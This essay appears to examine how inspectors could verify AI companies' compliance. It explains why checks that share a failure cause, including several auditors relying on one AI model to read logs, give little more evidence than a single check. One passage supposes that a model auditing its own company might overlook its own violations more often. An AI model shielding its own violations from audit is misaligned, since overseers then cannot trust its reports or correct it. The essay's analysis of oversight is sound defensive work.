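An inspector can learn something about a warhead from the radiation it emits, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. Chips look the same from outside whether they are running an approved model or an unapproved one. The inspector therefore needs evidence about the data inside the machines, and that data may include the company's most valuable secrets.

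AI inspectors also need continuous monitoring, because a company can replace a model in minutes, whereas a sealed warhead stays the same between visits. The threshold for what they monitor will become outdated as chips improve and developers find ways to get the same ability from less computing. Work that needs thousands of chips today may later fit on a few hundred. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before similar ones spread, and do not expect it to hold back a given ability forever.

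The two sides' incentives differ too. MacArthur and colleagues assume that both states want the treaty to succeed, and that a host will hesitate to abuse its position because it will be the inspector on the next visit. An AI company never inspects its regulator, so fear of the same treatment does not restrain it. Legal penalties would have to deter it from abusing its position.

AI models are easier to check than warheads in one respect. Genuine warheads differ slightly because of manufacturing, so an inspector has to allow some tolerance, whereas copies of a model's weights can be identical to the last digit, and a hash will reveal any change. The Oxford group says that hardware on sale today can already support limited checks of less sensitive computations. It estimates that building a system to check the most sensitive ones at scale may take a few years of intense effort.

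### Checks that fail together

Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent". This matters because several layers are much better than one only if they rarely fail for the same reason.

Suppose a network tap and a set of power sensors each miss 10% of violations. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same violation 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But if a fifth of each check's failures share a common cause, such as a flaw in analysis software that both use, both miss 2% of violations because of it. The other failures, 8% for each check, are unrelated and coincide about 0.64% of the time (0.08 × 0.08). Together, the two checks then miss about 2.6% of violations.

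| Number of checks | All miss, if failures are unrelated | All miss, if a fifth share a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

Adding checks with the same flaw cannot bring the combined miss rate below 2%. If a company that follows the rules always passes, the likelihood ratio of a clean result therefore cannot exceed 50. An inspector who starts with 50% confidence that the company complies could never get past about 98%. She would do better to address the cause of the shared failures. If she halved those failures, so that they made up a tenth of each check's total, two checks would together miss only 1.8%, less than any number of checks with the original flaw would miss.

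The same arithmetic applies to auditors who rely on one AI model. Suppose five firms with different owners, staff and sources of income audit a company, and each uses the same model to read the company's logs. If the model overlooks a certain kind of tampering, all five will miss it, and their five clean reports will give the regulator no more evidence on this point than one would. The problem would be worse if the firms used the model they were auditing, because it might overlook its own violations more often than those of others. METR ran this risk with GPT-5.6 Sol in its Hugging Face investigation.

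Firms could use different models, but that may help less than they expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models that judge other systems' work. The errors of their ten main judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for correlated measurements gives the same result, 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5, and implies that even an unlimited number of such judges would provide less information than five independent ones. Someone who ignored the shared errors would have wrongly treated a difference between two systems as statistically significant in up to 28% of comparisons.

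Better models may share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer or with the same basic design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more alike as models became more capable, and warned that people may come to rely on AI oversight just as its failures become more correlated. Using a different type of model may not prevent this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of AI judge tended to make mistakes in the same places. None of these studies involved audits of AI companies, where the correlations could be higher or lower.

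This affects Cankaya's design at the sixth step, where AI inspector agents may decide whether work broke the rules. The isolated computers come from different suppliers, but if they all ran the same agent, they could all make the same mistake. Baker and colleagues also consider AI auditors, which have one advantage over people, since an inspector can wipe the AI's memory of company secrets afterwards.

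Regulators can check whether such agents share blind spots before relying on them. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers and recording which mistakes they share. For an audit, people could plant known violations among ordinary records and see whether the firms' models missed the same ones. Adding a check that works in a completely different way, such as a power meter, would also help, because its faults are unlikely to coincide with a language model's misreading of a log.

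### The board's decision

If engineers built all this equipment and it worked, an inspector could establish that version 5.2 was the only model running at scale in the company's data centres, and a signed record could show that the board had approved it beforehand. This would be excellent evidence of coverage for large-scale use, but it would not rule out an unapproved copy serving a single office from a few chips, because Baker and colleagues' methods mainly address large-scale computing.

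The equipment would give the same readings even if managers had threatened to replace any board member who voted no, or if no member had read the test results. Baker and colleagues do not try to verify who owns or controls a company, although they think interviews and whistleblowers could help with such questions. An inspector who wanted to know whether the vote was free would have to talk to the members separately, away from their managers. Their answers could reveal any pressure and how much they had read. She would still have to judge whether they were wise to approve the model, which depends on how good the tests were and how much risk the public should accept.
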